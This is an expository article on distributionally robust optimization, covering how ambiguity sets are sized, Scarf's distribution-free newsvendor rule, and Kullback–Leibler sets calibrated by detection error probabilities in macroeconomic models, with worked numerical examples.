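# Sizing ambiguity sets in distributionally robust optimization, and what happens when the truth lies outside them

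## What an ambiguity set is and what it guarantees

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions under uncertainty when the probabilities are only partly known. The decision-maker specifies a set of possible probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss across that set. Histories of the method usually begin with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey, traces the field's roots to statistics, operations research and control theory, and describes its close links to machine learning.

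The method's guarantee depends on the ambiguity set containing the true distribution, meaning the one that will generate the outcomes once the decision is made. If the set contains it, a short proof gives an upper bound on the expected loss, but otherwise the proof gives no bound. The main practical questions are therefore how large to make the set and what happens to the decision when the set is too small or in the wrong place.

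### Why optimizing on a sample disappoints

Let x be the decision, ξ the uncertain outcome (demand, investment returns, traffic on a network) and h(x, ξ) the resulting loss. Let L(x, Q) be the expected loss of decision x when ξ follows the distribution Q. Someone who knew the true distribution P would choose x to minimize L(x, P). In practice, the decision-maker has only N past observations. The obvious substitute is to give each observation probability 1/N, which yields the empirical distribution P̂, and minimize L(x, P̂), the average loss over the sample. Operations researchers call this sample average approximation, and statisticians and machine learning researchers call it empirical risk minimization.

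For a decision fixed without looking at the data, the sample average loss is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss. Using the same data to choose the decision can bias the estimate downward. Let x̂ be the decision with the lowest sample average and x* the decision with the lowest true expected loss. Since x̂ minimizes the sample average, L(x̂, P̂) ≤ L(x*, P̂). Over repeated samples, the right-hand side averages to L(x*, P), the lowest achievable expected loss. So the sample average loss of x̂ is, on average, at most L(x*, P), which is itself at most the true expected loss L(x̂, P).

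Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which uses values to be maximized instead of losses. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) presents their examples and the same proof as above with the signs reversed. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. This rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

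In this example the options are equally good, so the choice does no harm and only the forecast is wrong. When the true values differ, the errors can also lead to the wrong option, but the disappointment shrinks as the values move apart because the estimates pick out the best option more often. (Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) fixed a simulation error in the paper's original numbers for this case, and the pattern remained.) Errors that the options share also reduce the curse. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount. The chosen one looks better than it is 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always coincide, in which case there is no bias.

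Researchers in other fields found the same effect separately. Kuhn and colleagues list its names as overfitting in statistics and machine learning, error maximization in portfolio choice, and optimization bias in stochastic programming.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value and picks the option with the highest resulting average. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the model of the errors are right. Ben-Haim asks where one gets these probabilities. Distributionally robust optimization requires only a set of distributions, with no weights attached, but a similar question remains about where the set comes from.

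### The min-sup formula

An older relative, robust optimization, does without probabilities. The decision-maker names a set Z of possible values for ξ and protects against the worst of them:

min over x of [ sup over z in Z of h(x, z) ]

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if they never reach a largest one. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Soyster in 1973. Their complaint about it is that it treats every value in Z alike and looks only at the worst, which can make it too cautious for practical use. Distributionally robust optimization keeps the worst case and moves it from single outcomes to distributions:

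min over x of [ sup over Q in S of L(x, Q) ]

The ambiguity set S often consists of all distributions within a fixed distance, called the radius, of a nominal distribution, which is usually the empirical distribution of the data. The worst-case distribution is the member of S under which the chosen decision has the highest expected loss. That expected loss is the certificate. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) uses this term for an upper bound on the loss a decision will incur on new data.

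In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) place the formula between two extremes. If S contains only the true distribution, the problem becomes the ordinary one of minimizing expected loss. If S contains every distribution on the possible values of ξ, it becomes robust optimization, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst value. A radius of zero around the empirical distribution gives the sample average problem again, with its curse.

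Suppose S contains two distributions. One action has an expected loss of 1 under the first and 5 under the second, while another action has an expected loss of 3 under both. The worst-case losses are 5 and 3, so the rule selects the second action, with a certificate of 3. Adding mixtures of the two distributions to S changes nothing, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the two losses and cannot exceed the larger one. Adding a distribution that is not such a mixture can change both the decision and the certificate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore want a set rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the decision needlessly cautious.

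### The certificate argument

Let x̂ now stand for the decision that solves the min-sup problem, and J for its certificate. Suppose that P, the true distribution, belongs to S. Then:

L(x̂, P) ≤ sup over Q in S of L(x̂, Q), because P is one of the distributions Q;

and the right-hand side equals J, by the definition of J.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn apply this proof to sets built around a sample, where the guarantee holds with some probability. Coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that a set built from the data contains the true distribution. If coverage is at least 95%, the true expected loss stays at or below the certificate in at least 95% of samples.

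The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the loss or how the decision-maker measures distance. It also addresses the optimizer's curse. Whether P lies in S does not depend on x, so if P is in S, the worst-case expected loss over S bounds the true expected loss for every decision simultaneously. The bound therefore still holds for a decision chosen after looking at the data. A sample average lacks this protection because, although it is unbiased for each fixed decision, choosing the decision with the lowest average introduces bias.

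The bound limits how much the decision loses but doesn't measure how well it compares with the alternatives. A decision with an acceptable certificate may still lose far more than x* would. The certificate limits the excess to J − L(x*, P), but computing that limit requires knowing P.

The first line of the proof relies entirely on the assumption that P is in S. In the two-action case, if the truth is a third distribution under which the second action has an expected loss of 50, the certificate is still 3, and nothing in the proof connects the two numbers. The bound can still hold by luck when P is outside S, for instance if P lies in a direction that doesn't hurt the chosen decision, so membership is sufficient for the bound but not necessary. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn count this among the reasons why a radius large enough to guarantee coverage is usually larger than a decision-maker needs.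 But someone who relies on the bound outside the set needs a separate argument for it.

*Extending Scope of Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2006) lists among the field's "tacitly accepted assumptions" that the decision-maker is fully responsible for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within this set". The set there contains data values, and the assumption carries over unchanged to sets of distributions. It may be defensible as a rule for assigning blame, but someone still bears the losses when the data fall outside the set.

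Ben-Tal and colleagues were themselves dissatisfied with it, and their example explains why sensible people choose sets that exclude some possibilities. In the example, someone is building a communication network without knowing how much traffic it will carry. Keeping delays as short during an exceptional event as on an ordinary day would be too expensive, but losing much of the traffic during the event would also be bad. A set containing every physically possible traffic pattern leads to an overly pessimistic design or to no feasible design, while a smaller set leaves out patterns that the builder knows can happen. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore proposed also requiring that performance deteriorate in a controlled way outside the set.

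### Reasons for choosing by the worst case

In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended judging a decision by the worst distribution in a set when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. He thought a minimax solution, which makes the greatest expected loss as small as possible, was in general "a reasonable solution" to such problems, but he stated this as a judgement and did not derive it. For gains instead of losses, the rule is called maximin: choose the option whose worst result over the set is best.

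Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls; urn B holds 100 balls, black and red in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a named urn has a named colour. Many people do not care which colour they back, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability explains these preferences, because preferring black from A to black from B implies that black from B has a probability below one half, and the same preference for red implies that red from B is also below one half, yet the two must add up to one. The preferences do make sense if the person considers a set of probabilities, say anything from 40 to 60 black balls in urn B, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that set.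 Each bet on B is then worth $40 and each bet on A $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler show which preferences lead to this rule. Four of their six axioms are routine: the person can rank all options consistently, a small enough change in probability does not reverse a strict preference, an option that is at least as good in every state of the world ranks at least as high, and the person is not indifferent among all options. The other two are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion requires that if someone is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Certainty-independence requires that someone who prefers f to g still prefers it after mixing each, in the same proportion, with an option that pays the same in every state. People who satisfy the axioms choose as if they had a utility function and a unique closed, convex set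 C of probability distributions, and ranked every option by its lowest expected utility over C. Conversely, anyone who chooses this way satisfies the axioms.

In this theorem, C is derived from the person's preferences, and no axiom requires it to contain the true distribution or to have any connection with data. Gilboa and Schmeidler remark that C can be read as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their result supports Wald's criterion, but the axioms don't imply that reading. So the axioms give a reason to take the minimum once there is a set, but they don't help decide how big the set should be.

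The Bayesian objection concerns the weakened axiom. Standard expected-utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, under which f stays better than g when the person mixes both with any option, constant or not. Someone with a single prior obeys it, but someone who follows the worst-case rule can violate it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to back black or red in urn B. The chance of winning is now one half whatever the urn contains, so the worst-case value is $50, although each bet alone is worth only $40. Under the standard axiom, a mixture of two equally good bets is as good as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler answer that the standard axiom ignores hedging, which the coin provides. A Bayesian can reply that nothing favours either colour in urn B, so the right probability is one half and there is nothing to hedge.

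In applications, the objection is mostly about how the candidate distributions are weighted. Suppose there are a hundred candidates. The first action loses 1 under 99 of them and 4 under the last, while the second action loses 3.9 under all of them. The worst-case rule chooses the second action because its largest loss is smaller. Someone who thinks the candidates equally likely expects a loss of only 1.03 from the first action and finds this choice absurd, as it does seem to be unless there is some special reason to fear the last candidate. Kuhn and colleagues cite much evidence that people, and also rhesus macaques, avoid unknown odds, but this is evidence that the preference is common, not that it is a good one.

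The choice between averaging over the candidate distributions and guarding against the worst of them matters less when the true distribution lies outside the set, because both approaches take the list of candidates as given. A decision-maker whose prior gives an event zero probability is as exposed to that event as one whose ambiguity set contains only distributions that give it zero probability.

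### Two ways for the truth to lie outside

The true distribution P can fall outside an ambiguity set because of sampling error. The observations come from P, but the empirical distribution of a finite sample differs from P, and in an unlucky sample the difference can exceed the radius. More data fixes this. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn rely on a theorem that the probability of the two distributions differing by more than a given distance falls exponentially with the number of observations, so at any fixed confidence level the radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate. The theorem assumes that P has light tails, meaning roughly that the probability of extreme outcomes falls exponentially.

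The observations may instead come from a distribution P₀ that differs from P, the distribution that will apply when the decision takes effect. Conditions may have changed since the data were collected, or the record may omit a kind of event. As more data of the same kind accumulate, the empirical distribution gets closer to P₀, and its distance from P approaches D, the distance between P₀ and P. When the empirical distribution is within r of P₀, the triangle inequality puts P at least D − r away from it. If r is also less than D/2, P lies outside the set of radius r centered on the empirical distribution. A decision-maker who shrinks the set as data accumulate, as the theorem permits, therefore ends up excluding P with near certainty. The statistical guarantees that Kuhn and colleagues review assume independent samples from the true distribution. They list guarantees for a target that differs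 from the source of the data among the topics they leave out.

We will use one example to compare different sets. A decision-maker has 100 recorded losses, evenly spaced from 0.005 to 0.995 in steps of 0.01, with an average of 0.5. An event that isn't in the record has a 1% chance of happening each time and causes a loss of 1,000. The true expected loss is therefore 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 10.5, which is 21 times the recorded average.

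The event may have been possible all along and missing from the sample by chance. The probability of 100 draws without it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability that it occurs exactly once is very slightly higher, also about 37%, and the sample average is then about 10.5. In the remaining quarter or so of samples, it occurs at least twice and raises the average to 20 or more. More draws reduce this sampling error. The chance of missing the event falls to about 5% with 300 draws and under 1% with 500.

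The record may also lack the event because it could never have contained it. The file might include only losses below some ceiling, or the event might have become possible only after the last entry. The chance of missing it is then 100% at any sample size. No statistical test on the hundred numbers can distinguish this case from one where the event was missed by chance, because the numbers are the same in both.

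If every distribution in the set puts all its probability on losses between 0 and 1, the certificate cannot exceed 1, however large the radius. To cover an expected loss of 10.5, the set must include distributions that put some probability on losses far larger than any of the hundred observed, and the decision-maker has to get the size of those losses from a source other than the observations.

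## Ordering stock when only the mean and variance are known

In Scarf's 1958 problem, a newsvendor decides how many papers to buy each morning, knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and customers who find none left buy nothing.

Suppose a newspaper costs a seller 2 and sells for 10, and demand D has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. An order of q newspapers gives a profit of 10 × min(q, D) − 2q. The ambiguity set contains every distribution of non-negative demand with this mean and standard deviation. Sets that limit quantities such as the mean and variance are called moment sets. The seller wants the order that maximizes the lowest expected profit over the set.

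### The bound on expected sales

Sales equal demand minus unmet demand. Every distribution in the set has the same mean demand, so the worst one for a given order is the one with the highest expected unmet demand. Write μ for the mean, σ for the standard deviation and (D − q)⁺ for unmet demand, which is D − q when demand exceeds the order and zero otherwise. Then:

(D − q)⁺ = ½ [ |D − q| + (D − q) ]

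The second term in the brackets averages μ − q. The average of |D − q| cannot exceed the square root of the average of (D − q)², which is σ² + (q − μ)². Call that square root s. Expected unmet demand is therefore at most ½(s + μ − q), and subtracting this from μ gives the bound on sales:

expected sales ≥ ½ (μ + q − s), where s = √(σ² + (q − μ)²)

For an order of 122.5, s is 37.5 and expected sales are at least 92.5.

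Some distribution in the set attains this bound. The average of |D − q| equals the square root of its average square only if |D − q| is constant, so demand must take just two values, q − s and q + s, which here are 85 and 160. For the mean to be 100, demand must be 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2. The standard deviation is then exactly 30, so this distribution belongs to the set. Under it, the seller has papers left over on 80% of days and turns away 37.5 customers on each of the others.

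The formula needs a correction for orders below 54.5, where q − s would be negative. For those orders the worst-case distribution puts demand at either 0 or 109.

### The order and its certificate

With price p and unit cost c, the worst-case expected profit is (p/2)(μ + q − s) − cq. It peaks where (q − μ)/s equals 1 − 2c/p, which is 0.6 in the example. Solving for q gives Scarf's rule:

q* = μ + (σ/2) × (2η − 1) / √(η(1 − η)), where η = 1 − c/p

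The quantity η is called the critical ratio. Here it is 0.8, so the order is 100 + 15 × 0.6/0.4 = 122.5. The certificate is 10 × 92.5 − 2 × 122.5 = 680.

No other order can guarantee more than 680. If demand is 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2, each paper from the 86th to the 160th sells with probability 0.2, so it brings in 2 on average and costs 2. Every order from 85 to 160 therefore earns 680 on average under that distribution, and orders outside the range earn less.

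Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) give the full rule in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*. It includes a second case, in which the seller should order nothing if the critical ratio is below σ²/(μ² + σ²), about 0.083 in the example.

A seller who knew that demand was normally distributed would order the 80th percentile, about 125. That is slightly more than Scarf's order of 122.5, so guarding against the worst case doesn't always mean holding extra stock. Under normal demand, Scarf's order has an expected profit of 715.6, barely below the 716.0 from the best order. Scarf compared his rule with a normal approximation to Poisson demand and found the orders very close for critical ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (Gallego and Moon, 1993) gives a short proof of the rule and also reports little loss of profit under normal demand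 for a wide range of ratios. The orders differ much more when running out costs far more than overstocking. At a critical ratio of 0.99, Scarf's rule gives an order of 248 papers in the example, while the best order for normal demand is 170.

### Why worst cases sit on a few points

Another proof of the bound shows why the worst-case distribution is so simple. For the order of 122.5, unmet demand at any demand level w is at most (w − 85)²/150. The average of this quadratic depends only on the mean and variance of demand, so for every distribution in the set it is (900 + 15²)/150 = 7.5, and expected unmet demand cannot exceed that. The quadratic equals unmet demand only at w = 85 and w = 160 and is greater everywhere else, so a distribution that puts any probability on other values must fall short of the bound.

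Other moment sets also have worst-case distributions with only a few support points. Finding the worst-case distribution is a linear program, because the expected loss and the moments are all weighted sums of the probabilities. When such a problem has a solution, it has one with no more support points than constraints, counting the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Fixing the mean and variance therefore requires at most three points. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the probability lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. Kuhn and colleagues give a distribution that attains this limit with three points, one at the mean and one on each side. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, note that worst cases in many distance-based sets also sit on a few points.

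### The charge of overconservatism

Under the worst-case distribution, demand is always either 85 or 160, which is unrealistic. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who object that worst-case distributions are "often unrealistic", so a decision tuned to them may do poorly in more likely conditions. Das and colleagues reply that the seller faces the consequences of the order, not of the distribution used to derive it. This is a good reply in the example so far, because the odd distribution leads to a sensible order.

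Scarf's rule does poorly in other cases. Suppose that demand has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, and that a newspaper costs 5.50 and sells for 10. The critical ratio is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, so Scarf's rule is to order nothing. This is because demand could be 0 on half of all days and 100 on the rest, in which case each newspaper up to the 100th would bring in 5 on average and cost 5.50. But if demand is in fact exponential, a common model with the same mean and standard deviation, a seller who orders nothing to avoid any loss forgoes an average profit of about 61, which the best order of about 30 newspapers would earn.

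One remedy is to restrict the shapes of the distributions in the set. For example, requiring them to be unimodal, with a single peak, excludes both of the two-point distributions above. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 11% of the probability to lie three or more standard deviations from the mean, but for unimodal distributions the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the limit to about 5%. Das and colleagues point out that such restrictions usually leave no closed formula for the order, so the seller has to find it numerically. The true distribution may also violate the restriction. If a kiosk outside a stadium has one peak in demand for match days and another for ordinary days, the unimodal set excludes the true distribution, however accurate the mean and variance are.

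Tsang and Shehadeh propose mixing the worst case with a distribution the decision-maker believes in. For losses, their rule chooses x to minimize

(1 − θ) × L(x, P̂) + θ × [ sup over Q in S of L(x, Q) ]

where P̂ is the empirical distribution and θ is a weight between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 this is the sample average problem, and at θ = 1 it is the usual min-sup problem. To see the effect, take the seller who ordered nothing and put the exponential distribution in place of P̂. With θ = 0.5 the order is about 26. It earns 59.5 if demand is exponential, close to the maximum, and loses about 13 on average in the worst case. The seller orders nothing only when θ reaches 0.9.

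This remedy gives up the original guarantee. The rule is equivalent to a min-sup problem over a smaller set, in which every distribution is a mixture that puts weight 1 − θ on the empirical distribution. When θ is below 1, the set therefore excludes every continuous distribution, because its members must all give positive probability to each value in the sample. Tsang and Shehadeh instead prove that, under mild conditions, some choice of θ makes the optimal value an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable expected loss, and the chosen decisions can converge to the best ones as data accumulate.

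### How the order fares when demand has a heavy tail

Das and colleagues also defend Scarf's order by asking for which demand distribution it would be exactly right. A seller who knows the distribution orders the quantity that demand stays at or below with probability η. Scarf's rule gives an order for each η, and reading those orders as percentiles defines a distribution, F*. In the example, F* gives zero demand a probability of 8.3%, and for w above 54.5 the probability of demand at or below w is:

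½ [ 1 + (w − μ) / √((w − μ)² + σ²) ]

At w = 122.5 this equals 0.8, as it should. The formula describes a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite.

So F* is outside Scarf's set, which requires a standard deviation of 30. But its mean is 100, and by construction its expected unmet demand equals the worst-case value at every order. The order of 122.5 therefore earns exactly 680 under F*, so the certificate holds for F* too.

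Real demand can have tails this heavy. Das and colleagues review studies of book sales in Italy, where a power law with an exponent typically below 2 fits the upper tail well, and on Amazon, where the estimated exponent is 1.2. When the exponent is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. A seller can still calculate a standard deviation from any sample, but the true distribution lies outside every moment set that requires a finite variance. Das and colleagues offer a set for this case that fixes the mean of demand and the mean of demand^α, where α can be any number above 1, including numbers below 2.

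They tested the robust orders on exponential, lognormal and Pareto demand, each with a mean and standard deviation of 50, at critical ratios of 0.97 and above. They replaced a share λ of the original distribution with F* and found the value of λ above which the robust order does better than the best order for the original distribution. That value falls towards zero as the critical ratio approaches 1, and they conclude that at high service levels the robust order does better with even a small amount of contamination.

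This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the contaminating distribution is the one for which the robust order is optimal, so the robust order must win once λ is large enough. For Scarf's original set and exponential demand, the paper's formulas put the required share at about 56% when the critical ratio is 0.99 and about 16% when it is 0.9999. Few sellers face ratios that extreme. If demand is not contaminated, the robust order can also be far too large. At a ratio of 0.99998, the best order for the paper's lognormal demand is 1,080, while Scarf's rule orders about 5,640. If the seller somehow knows the average fifth power of demand, using it instead of the variance lowers the robust order to 1,390.

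### Estimating the moments from data

Scarf's seller knows the mean and variance, whereas most sellers have to estimate them. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allow for errors in both. (They also gave the field its name, according to Rahimian and Mehrotra.) For a single uncertain quantity with sample mean μ̂ and sample standard deviation σ̂, their set contains every distribution of D that satisfies two conditions:

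(E[D] − μ̂)² ≤ γ₁ σ̂²

E[(D − μ̂)²] ≤ γ₂ σ̂²

E[ ] denotes an expected value. γ₁ limits how far the true mean may lie from the sample mean, and γ₂, which is at least 1, limits the spread. With several uncertain quantities, a covariance matrix replaces σ̂², and the first condition confines the vector of means to an ellipsoid.

Sample size determines how small the two parameters can be. The standard error of a sample mean is σ/√N, so γ₁, which limits a squared error, can fall in proportion to 1/N. The relative error in a sample variance falls only in proportion to 1/√N, so γ₂ approaches 1 at that rate. For roughly normal demand and 95% coverage, standard confidence limits give γ₁ ≈ 0.05 and γ₂ ≈ 1.4 with 100 observations, and γ₁ ≈ 0.013 and γ₂ ≈ 1.17 with 400.

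Delage and Ye's guarantee does not require normal demand. As Kuhn and colleagues summarize it, given independent samples from the true distribution, one can choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains that distribution with any desired confidence. The certificate argument then applies with the same confidence.

When the mean μ and standard deviation σ are known, the newsvendor's certificate at these prices is 8μ − 4σ. With 100 observations, a sample mean of 100 and a sample standard deviation of 30, the ambiguity set includes a mean as low as 93.3 together with a standard deviation as high as 34.9. Allowing for this estimation error reduces the order from 122.5 to 119.4 and the certificate from 680 to 607.

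The hundred recorded losses from the previous section show why any guarantee of this type needs some limit on extreme outcomes. Their standard deviation is 0.29, so with γ₁ = 0.05 the set allows expected losses up to 0.56, while the true expected loss, which includes the unrecorded event, is about 10.5. A set centered on those records would need γ₁ ≈ 1,200 and γ₂ ≈ 120,000 to contain the true distribution. About 37% of samples of this size don't contain the event, so parameters meant to give 95% coverage would give at most 63%. If the event appears once, the sample standard deviation rises to about 100 and the set widens enough to include the true distribution.

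### Why more data does not shrink the set to the truth

As observations accumulate, γ₁ can approach 0 and γ₂ can approach 1. Even in the limit, the set contains every distribution with the true mean and a standard deviation no larger than the true one. For the newsvendor, this includes normal demand, the two-point distribution on 85 and 160, and a constant demand of 100. A million sales records would show that demand takes more than two values, but the set depends only on their mean and variance.

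Kuhn and colleagues contrast this with sets defined by distance from the empirical distribution, which shrink to a single distribution as the radius goes to zero. With a moment set, both the certificate and the order may never converge to their ideal values. If demand is normal, the certificate rises from 607 with 100 observations to about 644 with 400 and approaches 680, while the best achievable expected profit is 716. The order approaches 122.5 instead of 125. That costs this seller less than half a unit of profit per day, but the seller with exponential demand and a paper cost of 5.50 would keep ordering nothing however many sales records came in.

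### When mean demand falls to 70

The seller in the earlier example orders 122.5 papers based on a certificate of 680. If mean demand drops to 70 after the data are collected, expected profit is at most 10 × 70 − 2 × 122.5 = 455, because expected sales cannot exceed mean demand. This bound holds whatever the variance or shape of the demand distribution, so the certificate is too high by at least 225.

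A much smaller fall in mean demand, from 100 to below 92.5, is enough to break the guarantee of 680, because the expected profit from this order is at most ten times mean demand, minus 245. Collecting more of the old sales records would only tighten the set around the old mean of 100.

A different order, however, would have recovered little of the lost profit. If demand is roughly normal with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 30, the order of 122.5 earns about 450, which is 230 less than the certified profit the seller relied on. The best order for the new conditions earns about 476, only 26 more.

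The seller could have included the fall in the set from the start. With a sample mean of 100 and a sample standard deviation of 30, this requires γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 2, far more than the sampling error from 100 observations would justify. The order drops to 92.5 and the certificate to 440, which holds if the mean falls to 70 and the standard deviation stays at 30. The smaller order earns about 62 less if demand stays normal with a mean of 100 (654 instead of 716) and about 26 more if demand falls, so it earns more on average only if the chance of the fall is above about 71%. A seller who puts that chance at 10% has good reason to leave the fall out of the set, but will then have no valid certificate if demand falls.

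## Sizing a Kullback–Leibler set by what the data could detect

Central banks and investors rely on statistical models of the economy that may be wrong. A central bank's model might understate how long a rise in inflation lasts. Macroeconomists usually set this problem aside by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the people in the model know the true probabilities. The standard defence is that people would eventually notice and correct any error in their beliefs. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, object that this defence assumes an infinite history of observations, while real people have only a few decades of data.

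Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took their alternative from robust control, the engineering of systems that perform well even if the models used to design them are somewhat wrong. Their decision-maker has one model, the nominal distribution, and wants decisions that also work under other models that he or she cannot reliably distinguish from it using the data. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the nominal one.

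### KL divergence and the worst-case distribution

Suppose a candidate distribution Q gives outcome i the probability qᵢ, and the nominal distribution P̂ gives it pᵢ. The KL divergence of Q from P̂, also called relative entropy, is:

D(Q‖P̂) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the nominal distribution describes a fair coin, a candidate with a 60% chance of heads has a divergence of 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.02, and one with a 90% chance has about 0.37.

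KL divergence suits a rule based on detection because it measures the average evidence that one observation provides against the nominal distribution when the candidate is true. A hundred tosses of the 60% coin raise the log-likelihood ratio by about 2 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the 60% coin.

To find the worst-case distribution for a given decision, write hᵢ for the loss in outcome i and charge a price θ for each unit of divergence. The problem is then to choose the probabilities qᵢ that maximize:

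Σ qᵢ hᵢ − θ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Because the probabilities must add up to one, the maximum occurs where the derivative with respect to qᵢ is the same for every outcome. This makes hᵢ − θ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) a constant, so:

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(hᵢ/θ) / M, where M = Σ pⱼ exp(hⱼ/θ)

The worst-case distribution therefore multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. A lower θ reduces the penalty on divergence and shifts more probability to high losses.

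The same formula gives the worst-case expected loss. No distribution has a negative divergence from the reweighted one, and writing this out for an arbitrary Q gives:

expected loss under Q ≤ θ D(Q‖P̂) + θ log M

Every member of a set of radius r has D(Q‖P̂) ≤ r, so its expected loss is at most θr + θ log M. Since this holds for every positive θ, the best bound is:

min over θ > 0 of [ θr + θ log M ]

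If some reweighted distribution has divergence exactly r, its expected loss equals this bound. The decision-maker can therefore search for one number θ instead of a whole distribution, however many outcomes there are.

The hundred recorded losses from earlier are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. With a radius of r = 0.02, the worst-case distribution makes the largest loss about twice as likely as the smallest, and the certificate is 0.558. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2020) derives an approximation for small radii. For losses, it is the nominal average plus √(2r) standard deviations, which also gives 0.558 here.

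### The detection error probability

A decision-maker can fix either the radius r or the penalty θ. Neither has an obvious everyday meaning, and observing how cautious people are is not enough to determine either. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on economic models of this kind, shows that a person who doubts the model can behave exactly like one who trusts it but strongly dislikes risk, because the same formula describes both.

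Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using detection error probabilities to "discipline" the amount of robustness. The calculation starts from a trial value of θ and the worst-case distribution it produces. A hypothetical statistician receives N observations and has to decide whether the nominal or the worst-case distribution generated them, with each equally likely beforehand. The best rule picks the distribution under which the data are more likely. The detection error probability is the average of this rule's error rates under the two distributions. It is 50% if the data are no help and close to zero if the rule is almost always right. The decision-maker chooses a minimum, perhaps 10%, and lowers θ until the detection error probability falls to that level.

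In one of QuantEcon's models, consumption grows by an average of 0.495% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and normally distributed shocks. Suppose the worst-case distribution lowers average growth by a tenth of a standard deviation, to 0.445%. With 200 quarters (fifty years) of data, the sample average has a standard error of about 0.035 points. A statistician who picks the model whose average is closer to the sample average will be wrong only if the sample average misses the true average by more than 0.025 points, half the gap between the models, in the direction of the other model. That is 0.71 standard errors, so the probability of picking the wrong model is 24%.

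The error probabilities below are from Anderson and colleagues, who calculated them for 200 quarters. The growth rates apply their reductions to QuantEcon's model.

| Reduction in average growth, in standard deviations | Average growth per quarter | KL divergence per quarter | Detection error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.445% | 0.005 | 24.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.395% | 0.020 | 7.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.345% | 0.045 | 1.7% |
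| 0.40 | 0.295% | 0.080 | 0.2% |

### How much of the return on shares doubt could explain

Anderson and colleagues applied these figures to a long-standing puzzle in finance. Investors earn more on shares than on safe bonds. In quarterly data, the best available trade-off is about 0.25 units of extra average return per unit of standard deviation, but standard models with plausible levels of risk aversion produce much less.

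In the theory of Anderson and colleagues, investors who guard against a worst-case model demand extra compensation for volatile assets. This compensation, per unit of standard deviation, equals the distortion in the first column of the table. The researchers judge that distortions somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect and that 0.4 is easy to detect. They conclude that doubts about small model errors could account for a substantial part of the 0.25. Such doubts could not comfortably account for all of it, because a distortion of 0.25 has a detection error probability of only about 4%.

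They repeated the exercise in three model economies, including one where average growth drifts slowly over time. The relation between detection error and compensation was very similar in all three, but different values of θ produced it. This is a good reason to choose the set's size by detection error, which has the same meaning in every model, and then calculate θ from that.

*Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009) used detection in the same way to reinterpret a finding by Thomas Tallarini. He had matched asset returns by assuming risk aversion of about 50 in the growth model above and about 75 in a model where consumption returns to a trend. Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds values of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios or insurance choices. The paper instead attributes the behaviour to doubt about the model, and QuantEcon describes the doubt required as modest.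 With the lecture's parameters and 235 quarters of data, however, risk aversion of 50 corresponds to a distortion of 0.245 and a detection error probability of only 3%. Requiring a probability of at least 10% would limit the distortion to about 0.167, roughly two-thirds of the amount needed. Doubt at that level would therefore explain much of the returns, but explaining all of them requires doubt that persists despite fairly strong evidence against it.

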